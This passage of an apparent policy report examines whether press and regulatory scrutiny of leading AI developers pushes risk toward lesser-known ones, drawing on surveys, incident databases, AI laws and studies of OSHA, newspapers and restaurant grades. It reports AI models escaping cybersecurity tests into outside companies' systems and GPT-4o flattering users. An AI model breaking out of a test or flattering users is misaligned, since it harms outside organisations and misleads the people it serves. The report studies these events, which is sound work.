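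For the displacement claim, total coverage matters more than coverage per user. A decision to shorten the tests on a new model is a single event, whether a million or a billion people will use the model. The chance that somebody reports it depends on how many people are watching the company, and far more reporters watch OpenAI than watch Moonshot. Coverage per user is useful for judging fairness, meaning whether the press criticizes a company more than the reach of its products justifies.

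### Which chatbots people know

A company has less reputation to lose if few people have heard of it. *Generative AI and News Report 2025* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2025) analysed surveys of about 2,000 people in each of six countries (Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US) in June and July 2025. ChatGPT was the best-known AI product in all six. The share of people who had heard of it ranged from 68% in Argentina to 79% in Denmark. Awareness of Gemini varied more, from 36% in Denmark to 59% in the US.

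Trust was even more concentrated. On average, 29% of people said they trusted ChatGPT, compared with 18% for Gemini and 12% each for Microsoft's Copilot and Meta AI. For most other brands the figure was below 10%, which the Reuters Institute attributes mainly to low awareness. The developers of those brands had little public trust to lose, and bad news about them would have meant little to most people.

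Use in the US didn't follow capability closely either. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports a survey from the third week of February 2026, in which 44% of American adults said they had ever used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 14% Meta AI, 8% Grok and 6% Claude. Two trailing developers, Meta and xAI, therefore had at least as many American users as Anthropic, whose models were among the best in the world. Pew's list doesn't include DeepSeek.

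Users seem to distinguish between brands they know. According to Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), seven of the ten leading AI brands in the US lost net trust over a year. xAI fell furthest, by 5.5 points, while Gemini gained six. "Leading" here means familiar, not capable. The survey can't show whether people were reacting to safety problems, politics or product quality.

### What incident counts can show

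Another way to measure scrutiny is to count the harms that people have publicly linked to each developer. The AI Incident Database is the main public collection. Its editors gather cases by hand from the news, as *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) explains, so it misses harms that the press doesn't report.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies the database's entries, covers incidents since 2015. Among the ten developers with the most reports, OpenAI leads with 14%, followed by Meta with 10%. The developer is unidentified in almost half of all incidents. CIOL, an Indian technology news site, reports 346 incidents for 2025. It likewise finds that reports named ChatGPT more often than any other tool, which it attributes to the size of ChatGPT's audience.

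The newest entries show the same ranking. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists 148 incidents that the database added between May and July 2026. In the titles of the first 122, ChatGPT or OpenAI's older model GPT-4o appears eleven times, Grok five times, Gemini three times and Claude once. Based on the user figures in the table above, that is about one incident per 100 million users for ChatGPT and four for Grok. The numbers are very small, and Grok's failures are easier to see because it answers people in public on the social network X. A bad reply from ChatGPT usually stays private until a lawsuit or a police investigation reveals it.

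No Chinese chatbot appears in those titles. DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen may have done less harm, but it is just as possible that nobody whose reports reach the database was looking. Atherton warns against using clusters of entries to measure how often a company causes harm, and cites Kosovo as an example. After noticing reports of fake election videos there, Atherton searched the local press and worked backwards in time. About fifteen of the new entries concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people, and most would otherwise have been hard to find from abroad. A similar search of the Chinese press might turn up many incidents involving Chinese models.

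Reporters also tend to name the company whose platform a harm appeared on. Atherton told TIME that when scams spread on Facebook or Instagram, reports implicate Meta but don't identify the tool the scammers used. This particularly favours developers of open-weight models, because they can't see who uses their models and the finished video or message need not include the model's name.

Press attention also depends on the kind of incident. AI Incident Database's *OpenAI* page lists how many press reports its editors have collected for each case. It lists 46 for the allegation that ChatGPT helped a man plan a mass shooting at Florida State University, but only 4 for a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models got out of a cybersecurity test and into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Editors may add more reports of the second case later, but the difference suggests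 that deaths and lawsuits attract far more press than failures during testing, even though testing failures reveal more about how a developer works. An obscure developer with few users will produce few stories about deaths and lawsuits, and it can keep its testing failures private.

### Do users leave?

The largest recent test came at the end of February 2026, when OpenAI took over the Pentagon contract that Anthropic had lost by insisting on limits. The deal was worth up to $200 million (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*). Many users called for a boycott of ChatGPT.

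In *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, Lee (2026) reports early estimates from Sensor Tower that Americans deleted the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on Saturday 28 February as they had the day before, and that one-star reviews rose by 775%. Claude rose to first place in Apple's US App Store, from 124th a month earlier.

Far fewer people stopped using ChatGPT. Its daily users in the US fell by 13% on the Saturday and another 5% on the Sunday, but that left them only 2% below the previous week. Visits to its website fell more, by 17% on the week. Worldwide, the app's daily users rose by 3% on the Monday. Very few people delete the app on a normal day, so even a fourfold rise in deletions can involve a small fraction of its users. Claude's growth looked large because it started with few users. ChatGPT had sixty times as many on mobile at the time.

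The boycott may still have had lasting effects. Claude's audience grew enormously over the following months, though new models and press coverage surely contributed. Fortune (2026) reported in early February, before the boycott began, that ChatGPT was already losing market share to Gemini, so the Pentagon deal can't explain all of its later losses. Fortune also cites an estimate by the research firm Apptopia that one in five AI users has more than one AI app. These users can switch by opening a different app.

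The episode has two weaknesses as evidence for the displacement claim. First, users were objecting to a military contract, and nobody had shown that OpenAI had cut its safety testing. Second, those who left seem to have gone largely to another leading developer. If anything, Anthropic gained from being seen to insist on limits, which would encourage leading developers to compete on caution. The boycott also doesn't show what would happen to a company like Moonshot, because no comparable number of users has ever turned against one.

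### What investors did to Google

The financial cost of a public mistake is easier to see at Alphabet, Google's parent company, because its shares trade every weekday. In February 2023 Google advertised Bard, its first rival to ChatGPT, with a sample answer that credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. A telescope in Chile had taken the first one in 2004. Reuters reported the error on 8 February, and Alphabet's shares fell by nearly 8% that day, reducing the company's market value by about $100 billion. Google said the mistake showed the need for rigorous testing, and that it was starting a programme of outside testers that week.

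However, shareholders were probably less upset about a wrong fact in astronomy than about the possibility that Google would lose its search business. Microsoft had presented a new version of its Bing search engine, built on OpenAI's technology, on 7 February, and many found Google's event the next day disappointing. A company that understood the fall in the share price this way would have had a reason to release its next product sooner instead of testing it for longer.

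A year later, users discovered that Gemini's image generator drew German soldiers of 1943 and America's founding fathers as people of various races. Google stopped it from generating people on 22 February 2024. The following Monday, Alphabet's shares fell about 4.5%, which cut its market value by roughly $90 billion. Google said it had tuned the generator to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the results unacceptable and promised staff better launch procedures and more thorough testing. Pictures of people returned about six months later, at first only for paying customers.

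In this case exposure clearly changed a product. But the fault came from a clumsy attempt to prevent an earlier complaint, that image generators showed too narrow a range of people. A developer that had made no such attempt would have avoided this scandal. The losses were also temporary, as Alphabet's shares regained their earlier level within about two months both times.

OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies in 2023 and 2024, so they had no daily share price that could fall after a mistake. Their investors could react only when the company next raised money or when someone sold existing shares, and by then other news would have mixed with any scandal. This difference doesn't neatly separate leading developers from trailing ones. Meta and Alibaba are publicly traded, but they earn most of their money from other businesses, so an embarrassing model is unlikely to move their share price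 much unless investors think, as they did with Bard, that it endangers the main business.

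## Do regulators ask more of leading developers?

Safety laws in the EU, California and New York are strictest for the developers that use the most computing power, and the two states' requirements also depend on revenue. In practice, the strictest rules cover the leading developers, but also xAI and some other trailing ones. Regulators have acted against DeepSeek and xAI as readily as against OpenAI, mostly over personal data or harmful content. The few official actions over dangerous capabilities or failed tests have been against OpenAI and Anthropic.

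### Where the laws draw their lines

All three laws measure training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act has two compute thresholds. A European Commission spokesperson quoted by The Stack put the lower one, for general-purpose models, at 10²³ operations. According to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

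The upper line is 10²⁵, and a model above it is presumed to have capabilities that pose a "systemic risk", according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the legal text as of July 2026. The developer must then also test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, points out that the Act applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

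California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. According to the National Law Review, it defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended, uses the same two thresholds and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

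| Law | Line | Main duties above it | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²³ operations | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | 3% of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | The above, plus testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | The same |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | A public report with each new model, incident reports | None in the main penalty clause |
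| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | The above, plus a published safety framework that the company must follow | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | A published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

Smaller companies in California must publish a report with each new frontier model, as the law firm ZwillGen notes. However, a bill analysis by the California Legislature describes fines only for large developers.

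### Who falls below them

DeepSeek shows how a famous developer can stay under the lines. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for every token, which is a word or part of a word. The company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives its larger model 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens of training data, so

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴

The formula puts the larger version of DeepSeek-V4 3% below the EU's upper threshold and at about a tenth of the American one. The smaller version comes to 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. But the formula leaves out the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant, which the EU also counts, so the larger model may be over the EU threshold. Outsiders can't tell, and the Act relies on developers to calculate their own totals and notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing it.

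A developer whose model was trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP has even fewer duties if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, but it is exempt from most of the documentation requirements. Many trailing developers release their models this way.

Moonshot would not be a large developer under California's law, however much compute it used, because its annual revenue of about $300 million is below the $500 million threshold. Investors nonetheless valued it at more than $20 billion in May 2026, according to Fortune. Alibaba and Tencent have invested in Moonshot, but their revenue would count toward the threshold only if one of them controlled it, because the law defines affiliates by control (the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text). The test also uses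 the previous year's revenue, so a fast-growing company can avoid being classed as large for months after passing $500 million.

Other trailing developers are well above the thresholds. Epoch AI identified 33 models over 10²⁵ operations by about the middle of 2025. Fourteen of them came from nine developers other than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including Mistral, Z.ai and the Saudi oil company Aramco. None came from DeepSeek. The highest estimate on the list was for xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, while OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was estimated at 6.4 × 10²⁵, below the American threshold. Many of these estimates are rough, but compute is clearly a better measure of the resources a developer put into a model than of the model's capabilities.

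The thresholds also apply to more trailing developers over time. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to cross the EU's threshold within months, and noted that experts and EU governments wanted it updated but the Commission had not committed to doing so. Epoch AI projected around 30 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027. So a developer a year behind the leaders may face today's full duties next year, unless it becomes efficient enough to stay below the threshold or lawmakers raise it.

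### China's rules follow the audience

China's main rules on generative AI date from August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its developer must carry out a security assessment and register the service with the authorities. By the end of March 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main regulator, had announced 346 registered services.

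Under a technical standard for the tests, the developer prepares at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, including political content, discrimination and infringement of personal rights. The developer must show that the model gives acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of at least 1,000 of these questions, and that it refuses at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer. Since September 2025, developers have also had to label AI-generated content.

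None of these duties depends on training compute or on what a model can do. This makes sense for rules that mainly concern content, since a small model can produce a forbidden sentence as easily as a large one. When Chinese regulators set numerical thresholds, they tend to base them on the number of users. For example, a December 2025 draft on companion chatbots would require a security assessment at one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The government also wanted to encourage the industry, and the 2023 rules exempt research and products that the Chinese public can't use. A national framework from September 2025 covers weapons and loss of control over AI, but it is voluntary.

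An obscure Chinese company therefore can't count on launching a public chatbot in China without official attention, which weakens the displacement claim there. But a company can meet these requirements without testing whether its model helps people break into computers or make weapons. The registration rules also don't seem to cover releasing a model's weights to developers abroad, which is how most foreigners come to use Chinese models.

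### What regulators have done

The table lists the main public actions, including some that only asked for information.

| Developer | Date | Authority | Ground | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2023 | Italian data protection authority | Use of personal data, a data leak, no age checks | Four-week block of ChatGPT; €15 million fine in 2024, which a Rome court annulled in March 2026 |
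| Luka (Replika) | February 2023 | Italian data protection authority | Risks to children and vulnerable users, use of personal data | Block; €5 million fine in 2025 |
| Z.ai | January 2025 | US Commerce Department | Support for China's military modernisation | Restrictions on US exports to the company |
| DeepSeek | January 2025 | Italian data protection authority | Unsatisfactory answers about personal data | Block |
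| DeepSeek | Early 2025 | Governments of Taiwan and Australia | National security | Bans on official devices |
| DeepSeek | February 2025 | South Korean privacy regulator | Transfers of user data abroad | No new downloads for about ten weeks |
| DeepSeek | June 2025 | Italian competition authority | Too little warning about false answers | Case closed in January 2026 after promises of clearer warnings |
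| OpenAI, Google, Meta (with Instagram), xAI, Snap, Character.AI | September 2025 | US Federal Trade Commission | Effects of companion chatbots on children | Orders to supply information for a study |
| Meta | December 2025 | European Commission | Rival AI assistants' access to WhatsApp | Antitrust case opened |
| Google | December 2025 | European Commission | Use of publishers' content and YouTube videos for AI | Antitrust case opened |
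| xAI (Grok) | January 2026 | Governments of Indonesia and Malaysia | Sexualised images of real people | Temporary blocks |
| xAI and X (Grok) | January 2026 | UK regulator Ofcom, European Commission, California's attorney general | Sexualised images of real people | Investigations opened; X restricted image editing |
| Anthropic | June 2026 | US Commerce Department | National security | Suspension of Claude Fable 5; later versions on sale by autumn |
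| OpenAI and Anthropic | October 2026 | EU AI Office | Models that escaped tests and entered outside systems | Requests for information; no formal investigation by 6 December |

Public fame explains the entries in this table better than capability does. DeepSeek drew action in several countries within weeks of becoming famous, and xAI has many entries although it trails in capability. Replika comes from a small company, but it was well known and parents were worried about it. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, chose companies whose chatbots children use, so it included Snap and Character.AI and left out Anthropic. Moonshot and Mistral don't appear in the table.

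Large companies also attract cases that have little to do with safety. The two antitrust cases that the law firm Macfarlanes describes concern market power. *EU opens antitrust inquiry over Google's AI search summaries* (Sinico, 2025) reports that the Commission is investigating whether Google pays publishers fairly and lets them keep their work out of AI summaries, both of which Google could do without any more safety testing.

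### Different questions for different companies

Regulators examining Chinese developers have mostly looked at where user data goes, what the models censor and whether the developers help the Chinese state. In November 2025, Taiwan's National Security Bureau warned that five Chinese AI apps collected too much data and gave politically biased answers. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, American officials have accused DeepSeek of using smuggled chips and of training its models on the outputs of American models. US government researchers have also tested Chinese models' safeguards, but the tests only provide information and carry no penalty.

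By 2026, officials were increasingly asking OpenAI and Anthropic how powerful their models were and whether the companies could contain them. That year, before the EU's enforcement powers took effect, a member of the European Parliament responded to Anthropic's Mythos model by asking whether the Commission had enough staff to oversee such systems, according to Agence Europe.

Nationality is only part of the explanation. In 2023 Italy blocked ChatGPT under the data protection law it used against DeepSeek two years later. A privacy regulator can question any company about personal data, but it has no power to ask whether a model can design a weapon. The AI Office, which can ask about such risks, could not enforce its rules until August 2026. The contrast between DeepSeek and the leading developers therefore partly reflects when each came under scrutiny and which regulator was involved.

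Still, the difference affects incentives. A block over data transfers gives DeepSeek a reason to store data elsewhere or leave the country, but not to test for dangerous capabilities. People can also still run the open-weight model on their own computers, which sends no data to China but lets them remove the safeguards.

The Fable 5 order exposed another gap, because the Commerce Department can order an American company to suspend a model but can't order a company in Beijing to do so. It could restrict American customers' use of a Chinese model, but copies of open weights would still circulate elsewhere. Two weeks before Moonshot released Kimi K3, *US AI restrictions face scrutiny as Chinese models gain ground* (Hsiao, 2026) described Z.ai as catching up with American companies in cybersecurity while Washington tightened its oversight. In mid-July, Fortune described Kimi K3 as close to Fable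 in capability.

### Does owning up attract investigators?

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face. On 31 July, Anthropic announced that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during testing. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that Commission officials said the same day that they were in talks with both companies.

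The Commission then sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the US, Europe and Asia, as *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported in August. A group that large must have included trailing developers, though the Commission didn't name the recipients. *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (Nemko Digital, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission had skipped some developers with which it was already in close dialogue.

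By October, the only known follow-up concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both had voluntarily handed over documents, but that the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could lead to fines. Two days later, the investigations had not opened. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson who said it was still assessing the replies, and adds that the decision could slip to January. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that it therefore does not cover accidents during testing.

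CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked another company during a test, and in September the Indian Express reported that Gemini had broken into three companies, as many as Claude had. Meta and Google confirmed the incidents, but neither appears in the reports of planned investigations. This is what one would expect if regulators targeted companies that publish their own failures.

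The evidence is thin, though, with only two companies on each side. The OpenAI and Anthropic cases also came first, just as the Commission received its new powers and wanted to show that it would use them. Meta and Google may have been among the companies already talking to the Commission in private. OpenAI also could not have relied on the attack staying secret, since Hugging Face investigated it too. Hall reports in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model for this after American ones refused to analyse some of the malicious code.

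Limited staff could produce the same pattern even if regulators had no wish to punish openness. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on safety, and Fortune later reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor companies, including newcomers, OpenAI and DeepSeek. If all 38 worked on safety, the office would have 78 safety staff, fewer than three for each of the 30 companies that received requests. Published incidents are an obvious place for such a team to start, because finding unpublished ones at unfamiliar companies takes far more work.

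EU law makes silence risky for some developers. A developer with a model above the EU's upper threshold must report serious incidents, while one below it has no equivalent duty. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office can fine a company for incomplete or misleading answers. Employees can also report violations through a confidential whistleblower channel.

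### Reaching developers below the lines

Article 51 of the EU AI Act already allows the Commission to designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ floating-point operations as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel of 60 experts. Commission guidance on AI agents adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. But the criteria also include the number of users, and a model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market. The Commission would have to notice an obscure model first, and then designate it on the basis of its abilities.

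Researchers disagree about whether compute should remain the starting point. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly, so a fixed threshold will miss capable small models. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend compute as an initial filter because a developer can estimate it before training and a regulator can check it easily. They would use tests of the finished model to decide which precautions are necessary. The disagreement matters most for models like DeepSeek-V4, which a filter at 10²⁵ might exclude from those tests.

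In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that covered models even below the compute threshold if they were trained on a frontier model's outputs and the computing cost more than $5 million. This provision targets trailing developers directly, but enforcing it requires proof of whose outputs went into the training data.

Lawmakers could instead regulate the businesses that use models. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including what an agent has permission to do. European regulators have authority over a French bank that installs a Chinese open-weight model, even if the model's developer ignores them. But rules for the bank would not stop a criminal from using the same model.

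The main argument for exempting small companies is about fixed costs. Suppose writing a safety framework, running the tests and filing the reports costs $5 million a year regardless of a company's size. That is 10% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 million, and less than 0.01% for Anthropic at its October run rate. Imposing the full duties on everyone could drive out small competitors and university groups whose models pose little danger, leaving the market to the companies that can most easily afford to comply.

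This argument supports an exemption, but it doesn't obviously support one as high as $500 million, where the same $5 million would be 1% of revenue. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, lawmakers raised the threshold from $100 million to answer opponents' concerns. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits and excluded models below the compute threshold. Revenue is a poor measure of danger, and the threat of lawsuits is already weaker for a small company because its assets are limited. If cost is the obstacle, a public body could pay to test capable models from small developers, so that the models are still examined but the developers avoid most of the cost.

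## Do companies become safer when their failures are made public?

Companies in other industries often become safer after their failures are made public, at least when the news names a particular company and somebody has the power to punish it. Researchers can measure this for factories and restaurants because inspectors record failures there whether or not the press covers them. Nobody inspects AI developers that way, so the evidence on AI is a handful of scandals after which a developer changed something, usually within days or weeks. Most of the changes dealt with harm that users could see.

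### Fines in the local paper

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects American workplaces and fines employers for dangerous conditions. In May 2009 it told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever a fine reached $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. Employers didn't know about the threshold. Workplaces with fines just above it were therefore much like those with fines just below it, except that they were more likely to appear in the newspaper. Johnson (2020) used this rule in *Regulation by Shaming* to study how the publicity affected other workplaces nearby.

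In a draft of the paper, Johnson (2017) estimates the effect of one press release. When OSHA later inspected workplaces in the same industry within 5 kilometres, it found 0.45 fewer violations per inspection around sites just above the threshold than around sites just below it. But regional offices often ignored the rule, so crossing the threshold raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points. The effect of one release is therefore 0.45 divided by 0.26, or about 1.7 fewer violations per inspection. That is a 73% fall from the average of 2.36 around sites below the threshold. Accidents serious enough to trigger an inspection, such as deaths, also fell by nearly half around sites just above the threshold.

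The published paper estimates that OSHA would need 210 inspections to prevent as many violations as one press release. The draft, which counted only workplaces within 5 kilometres, put the number at 40 or more. Slides from Johnson (2022) show an effect up to 50 kilometres away. Because the number of inspections depends on what one counts, the percentage is the better guide.

This result seems to count against the displacement claim. Exposing one employer made its neighbours more careful, and if AI worked the same way, a scandal at OpenAI would also make Moonshot more careful. However, OSHA can inspect little-known workplaces, and it issued press releases based on the size of the fine, not the employer's fame, so neighbouring employers had good reason to think they could be next. Managers at an obscure AI developer may conclude that scandals like OpenAI's happen only to companies like OpenAI.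 The OSHA effect had a similar limit, since workplaces in other industries didn't improve, however close they were to the exposed employer.

Publicity also worked only when employers had reason to fear a response. According to *Regulation by shaming* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the paper, workplaces improved where unions were strong but not where they were weak. In the condition *d* · *x* · *b* > *c*, a press release raises *d*, but this has little effect if *x* is close to zero, because hardly anyone will act on the news. At an AI company, senior researchers are probably the closest equivalent to a strong union, since they are scarce and can easily find work at a rival.

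Violations of kinds that the press release didn't describe fell at least as much as those it did. This is evidence against another explanation Johnson considered, that managers had simply learned from the release what OSHA was cracking down on. The publicised sites themselves also had fewer violations at later inspections, but Johnson had few such cases and calls the result suggestive.

### When the reporters leave

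*When the local newspaper leaves town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, 2022) examines what happens when companies lose press scrutiny. It covers 33 closures of American daily newspapers between 2003 and 2015, and tracks 1,357 nearby facilities of listed companies for three years before and after each closure. Violations at these facilities rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2% relative to facilities elsewhere in the same state, so the average penalty per violation also rose.

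A declining town might lose its newspaper and its factory's safety budget at the same time. To account for this, Heese and colleagues looked at newspaper closures that followed the arrival of Craigslist, a classified advertising website that took revenue from newspapers but did not directly affect factory safety. Violations rose after those closures as well. The rise was also concentrated in counties with few other local papers, as one would expect if the loss of reporting caused it.

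The increase came mainly from large companies and from those that local papers had covered most, though the statistical evidence for this is weaker than for the main result. Less visible companies showed no clear change, presumably because reporters had never paid them much attention. This supports the second step of the displacement claim, that companies have more to lose from misconduct when they are closely examined. It doesn't show that the less visible companies behaved worse to begin with. Those companies were also all listed on a stock exchange, so they were hardly as obscure as a small AI developer can be.

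The figures cover only violations that regulators caught. But toxic releases, which companies have to report themselves, also rose by 18.3% after a newspaper closed at the 862 facilities with such data, so closer inspection doesn't seem to explain the change. A more relevant limitation is that a company with many plants could have shifted its rule-breaking to places that had lost their newspaper, which Heese and colleagues can't rule out. Some of the 15.2% rise would then be misconduct that had moved between plants. The displacement claim is that misconduct moves between companies in the same way.

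### A letter in the restaurant window

Before 1998, health inspectors in Los Angeles County scored restaurants out of 100, but customers almost never saw the scores. Inspectors couldn't impose fines and closed restaurants only in extreme cases. In November 1997, a television channel broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurants. Two months later, inspectors began giving restaurants cards marked A, B or C to display in the window.

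Jin and Leslie (2009), in *Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene*, analysed 127,111 inspections of 24,304 restaurants from before and after hygiene cards went up in restaurant windows. Before the cards, chain restaurants scored 3.7 points higher than comparable independent ones. A bad meal at one branch can put a customer off the whole chain, so chains had more to lose from poor hygiene. Afterwards, independents improved by 3.9 points more than chains, although chains stayed somewhat cleaner on average.

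Chains might find it cheaper to keep their kitchens clean. Jin and Leslie therefore compared company-owned branches with those franchised to local owners, since both have much the same kitchens and costs. A franchisee who skimps on cleaning keeps all the money saved but shares the damage to the chain's reputation with every other branch. Before the cards, Burger King's company-owned branches averaged 87.0 points and its franchised ones 82.1. Afterwards both averaged about 94. At McDonald's, by contrast, franchised branches scored slightly higher than company-owned ones even before the cards. Across all chains, though, franchised branches scored slightly lower before the cards and about the same afterwards.

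Restaurants offer the closest parallel to famous and obscure AI developers. Better-known restaurants were cleaner even while hygiene scores were secret, as the displacement claim would predict. Publishing comparable information about every restaurant then helped most where reputation had been weakest. But reputation alone hadn't achieved much. Chains made up only 11% of restaurants, and about three-quarters of all restaurants fell short of an A before grade cards were introduced.

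Makofske (2020), in *Mandatory disclosure, letter-grade systems, and corruption*, points out that letter grades create a strong incentive to manipulate scores that fall just below a threshold. An AI developer could similarly train a model to pass a well-known safety test. The evidence that restaurant grade cards made customers healthier is also weaker than the evidence that they raised scores. Jin and Leslie had linked the cards to a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food poisoning, and other researchers questioned the method. Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by the finding in their reply, *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, but the fall was not statistically significant when they compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California.

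### Listed polluters and chemical companies

Greater visibility does not necessarily make companies more careful. Companies on a stock exchange must disclose far more about themselves than private ones, but *Corporate Governance and Pollution Externalities of Public and Private Firms* (2020) found that independent private firms were less likely to pollute or incur penalties from the Environmental Protection Agency than listed firms in the same industry and place. The paper used American data on greenhouse gas emissions from 2007 to 2016. Private firms with financial sponsors, such as private equity funds, were no cleaner than listed ones.

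Both kinds of private firm are less visible than listed companies, but only the independent ones polluted less, so what owners want may matter more than how much outsiders can see. Shareholders read accounts to learn about profits, not pollution. Oversight may still help, since the 2019 draft by Shive and Forster reports lower emissions at listed firms with larger boards and more mutual-fund investors. The comparisons between private and listed firms can't show what would happen if a private firm went public, because the firms chose their type of ownership. Still, they are a reason not to assume that Anthropic's stock-market listing will make it more careful.

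The chemical industry shows how public pressure can lead to action that achieves little. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) recounts that the American trade association started its Responsible Care programme in 1989 in response to the industry's poor public image. Members agreed to follow a common code of conduct. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that Lenox studied a sample of 1,500 chemical companies and found that members improved their pollution control significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole, after allowing for plant size and product type. The programme had no means of enforcing its code, and *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) concludes that self-regulation is hard to keep effective without explicit sanctions.

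Lenox attributes part of the problem to the fact that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. Each company can then benefit from the shared reputation while leaving others to maintain it. An OSHA press release, by contrast, names one employer. AI companies have also made joint promises, including the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul. If the public blames "AI" for an accident rather than the developer responsible, an obscure signatory has as little reason to keep such a promise as a careless chemical company had.

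### Four scandals in AI

The table sets out what happened after four failures became public. All four involve famous companies.

| Episode | Developer's position | What came out | Time to response | What changed | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit agreements, May 2024 | OpenAI: at the front, famous | Departing staff risked losing their shares unless they promised never to criticise the company | One day | OpenAI dropped the threat and, within a week, released most former staff from the promise | Yes, as far as outsiders know |
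| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | OpenAI: at the front, famous | ChatGPT flattered users and praised their bad ideas | Three days after release | OpenAI withdrew the update and promised to test for flattery before future launches | Partly: the update didn't return, but later lawsuits blamed GPT-4o for similar behaviour |
| Chatbot rules for minors, August 2025 | Meta: trailing, famous | Internal rules allowed romantic or sensual conversations with children | Before publication | Meta deleted the passages and, two weeks later, restricted what its chatbots discuss with teenagers | Yes: in January 2026 Meta went further and paused teenagers' access to its AI characters |
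| Sexualised images, January 2026 | xAI: trailing, famous | Grok undressed real people, including children, in photos on X | About a week after wide coverage began | X limited image editing to paying users, then banned edits that put real people in revealing clothes | Partly: reporters could still get such images in February |

The press exposed two of these failures when Vox uncovered OpenAI's exit agreements and Reuters obtained Meta's rules. Meta removed the offending passages after Reuters asked about them but before the story was published. The prospect of exposure was enough to prompt the change, as it was for employers near the sites OSHA publicised. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues mention two similar cases. Google adjusted its AI search summaries in 2024 after one suggested putting glue on a pizza, and Apple began asking users for permission to review Siri recordings after the Guardian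 revealed that contractors were listening to them.

Users exposed the other two. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o failure is more informative than the screenshots users posted. Some expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its standard tests looked good and a trial group of users liked it. Public embarrassment then led the company to revise how it decides whether to launch a model, which is a broader change than withdrawing one product.

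But users sometimes object when a product is made safer. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, many customers complained that they had lost a companion, and the company brought the old model back for subscribers within days. Google likewise withdrew Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people in 2024 after complaints about an attempt to fix an earlier fault.

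Four well-known cases can't give a success rate, because people remember a scandal that ended in an apology and a new policy better than one that the company waited out. The cases don't show how exposure would affect a little-known developer either. Character.AI, a much smaller company, also changed its product for teenagers under pressure, but parents and politicians already knew of it by then.

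### Did exposure work on Grok?

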